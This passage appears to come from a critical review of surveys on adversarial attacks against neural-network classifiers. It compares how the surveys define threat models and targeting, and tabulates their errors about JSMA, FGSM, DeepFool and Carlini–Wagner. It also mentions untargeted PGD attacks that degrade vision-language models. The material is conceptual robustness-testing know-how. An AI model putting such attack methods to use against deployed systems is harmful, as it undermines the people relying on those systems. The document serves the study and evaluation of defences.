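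Grey-box attackers have very different abilities. One who knows the architecture can train a similar network and craft adversarial examples against it, which may also fool the target. One who knows only that a malware detector is 95% accurate does not know which bytes to change. A success rate for a "grey-box attack" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states exactly what the attacker knows.

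The 2015 taxonomy has no level for an attacker who knows the layers but not the weights, because its term "network architecture" covers both. It includes a level for an attacker with similar training data.

The same attack can be labelled both grey-box and black-box. Guo and colleagues cite *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* as an example of grey-box work, despite its title. This fits their definition, since the attacker in that paper starts with a few images like those in the training set.

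### Targeted and untargeted

The meaning of "targeted" has changed since 2015. Aryal and colleagues use "targeted misclassification" for what Papernot and colleagues call "source/target misclassification". Aryal and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a model to assign a malicious program from family A to family B.

Fooling images have been classified in opposite ways. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues gave them as an example of targeted misclassification, but *Adversarial Examples* lists them as untargeted. "Targeted" fits better, because Nguyen and co-authors searched for an image that the network would confidently assign to each class. Fooling images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, since they have no correct class for a person to recognise.

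*Adversarial Examples* also lists the basic iterative method only as untargeted, although the paper that introduced the method included a version aimed at the least likely class. The survey describes that version a few pages later.

The same survey divides attacks into false positives and false negatives, terms that suit a detector with two possible answers. A malicious program classified as harmless is a false negative, and a harmless one flagged as malicious is a false positive. The terms work poorly for digits, because misreading a 3 as an 8 is neither. The survey counts nearly all adversarial images as false negatives because people can recognise them and the network can't.

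For models that answer in words, "untargeted" can mean that the attacker only wants worse answers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran what they call untargeted PGD on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision and measured how much accuracy fell on questions about pictures.

### Errors in the descriptions

Some differences between surveys are plain mistakes. The following claims conflict with the papers that introduced the attacks.

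| Claim | Where it appears | Original paper |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA is a black-box attack | Aryal and colleagues | The attacker needs the weights |
| JSMA's attacker knows the training data | Pauling and colleagues | The attacker doesn't need the training data |
| JSMA measures perturbations with L2 | *Adversarial Examples* | The experiments count changed pixels, which is L0 |
| FGSM sets no limit on the perturbation | *Adversarial Examples* | No pixel changes by more than ε |
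| People can't recognise digits with more than 14.29% of pixels changed | Pauling and colleagues | People read 71% of these digits correctly |
| DeepFool is targeted | Gao and colleagues' FastJSMA paper | DeepFool moves towards the nearest boundary, whichever class lies behind it |

Aryal and colleagues write that JSMA is a black-box attack whose "only assumption" concerns differentiable activation functions. They probably misread a sentence in the 2015 paper, which gives its "only assumptions" as a network without loops and with differentiable activation functions. These assumptions describe which networks the attack works on, and the paper states separately that the attacker must know the weights. Later in their survey, Aryal and colleagues contradict themselves by describing all the attacks they cover before ZOO, including JSMA, as white-box.

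They also write that the network learns the forward derivative during training. In the original paper, the network learns the function F, and the attacker then differentiates it.

The error about training data probably comes from the broad definition of "white-box". Pauling and colleagues correctly call JSMA a white-box attack, but their definition includes access to the training data, so they attribute that access to JSMA too. The original paper rules this out in a footnote. The paper may have added to the confusion by placing JSMA in the "upper right-hand corner" of its diagram, where the attacker with the most knowledge would be.

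*Adversarial Examples* labels JSMA an L2 attack, which conflicts with the survey's own description of JSMA as changing 4.02% of the features, an L0 measure. The survey gives the same label to a version of JSMA that attacks an Android malware detector. When every change is from 0 to 1, L2 is the square root of L0, so both norms rank JSMA's perturbations in the same order. But JSMA looks weak under L2 when compared with attacks designed for that norm, such as the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack.

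The survey's table lists the Carlini–Wagner and one-pixel attacks under L0, but not JSMA. Under L∞, it includes the basic iterative method with momentum, but not FGSM or the basic iterative method without momentum. It describes those two as "element-wise" and without a limit.

The survey also misdescribes the Carlini–Wagner loss. It defines Z as the softmax function, whereas Carlini and Wagner use Z for the logits. The survey's definition gives a margin between probabilities, which did much worse in the original tests. The survey also gets a sign wrong: the loss should be zero or negative, not zero or positive, exactly when the attack succeeds.

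### Which classification to use

Someone choosing attacks to test a network should sort them first by norm, because an L0 attack such as JSMA doesn't measure how well the network withstands changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. They should then sort by the access each attack needs, because a query attack can reveal that a defence has only masked its gradients. Sorting by algorithm is less helpful, because a survey may list FGSM and PGD separately even though PGD usually succeeds on almost every input where FGSM does.

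What an attacker knows, wants and can change matters more than the norm for describing a real attacker. The malware attacks in Aryal and colleagues' survey show why. One attack adds bytes only at the end of the file, and another also uses gaps between its sections. A third changes the file's header but leaves alone two fields that Windows needs to read the program. An attack that destroys the program could change the same number of bytes as one that leaves it working. Grouping these attacks first by file type makes sense because the file type determines which changes are possible.

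Security teams also need to know the stage of an attack and the kind of harm it does. Pauling and colleagues distinguish attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. JSMA attacks integrity by making the model give wrong answers. An attacker could harm availability by flooding an intrusion detector with false alarms until it became too slow or unreliable to use. A classification that covers only the size and direction of a perturbation would miss this difference.

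Surveys should classify physical attacks by the system attacked as well as the setting. Guo and colleagues write that stickers could reliably make autonomous systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. According to a footnote in *Adversarial Examples*, the same method was ineffective against two standard object detectors, which have to find a sign in the scene as well as identify it. In the later tests on four car models, most attacks failed every time, which is another reason not to assume that an attack on a classifier will work on a whole vehicle.

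Huang and colleagues separate attacks from verification, which must provide a guarantee. This distinction matters to someone deciding whether a network is safe to use. They also distinguish guarantees based on a mathematical proof from statistical ones, which have a known margin of error. Randomized smoothing combines both approaches, using a proof and an estimate from random samples.
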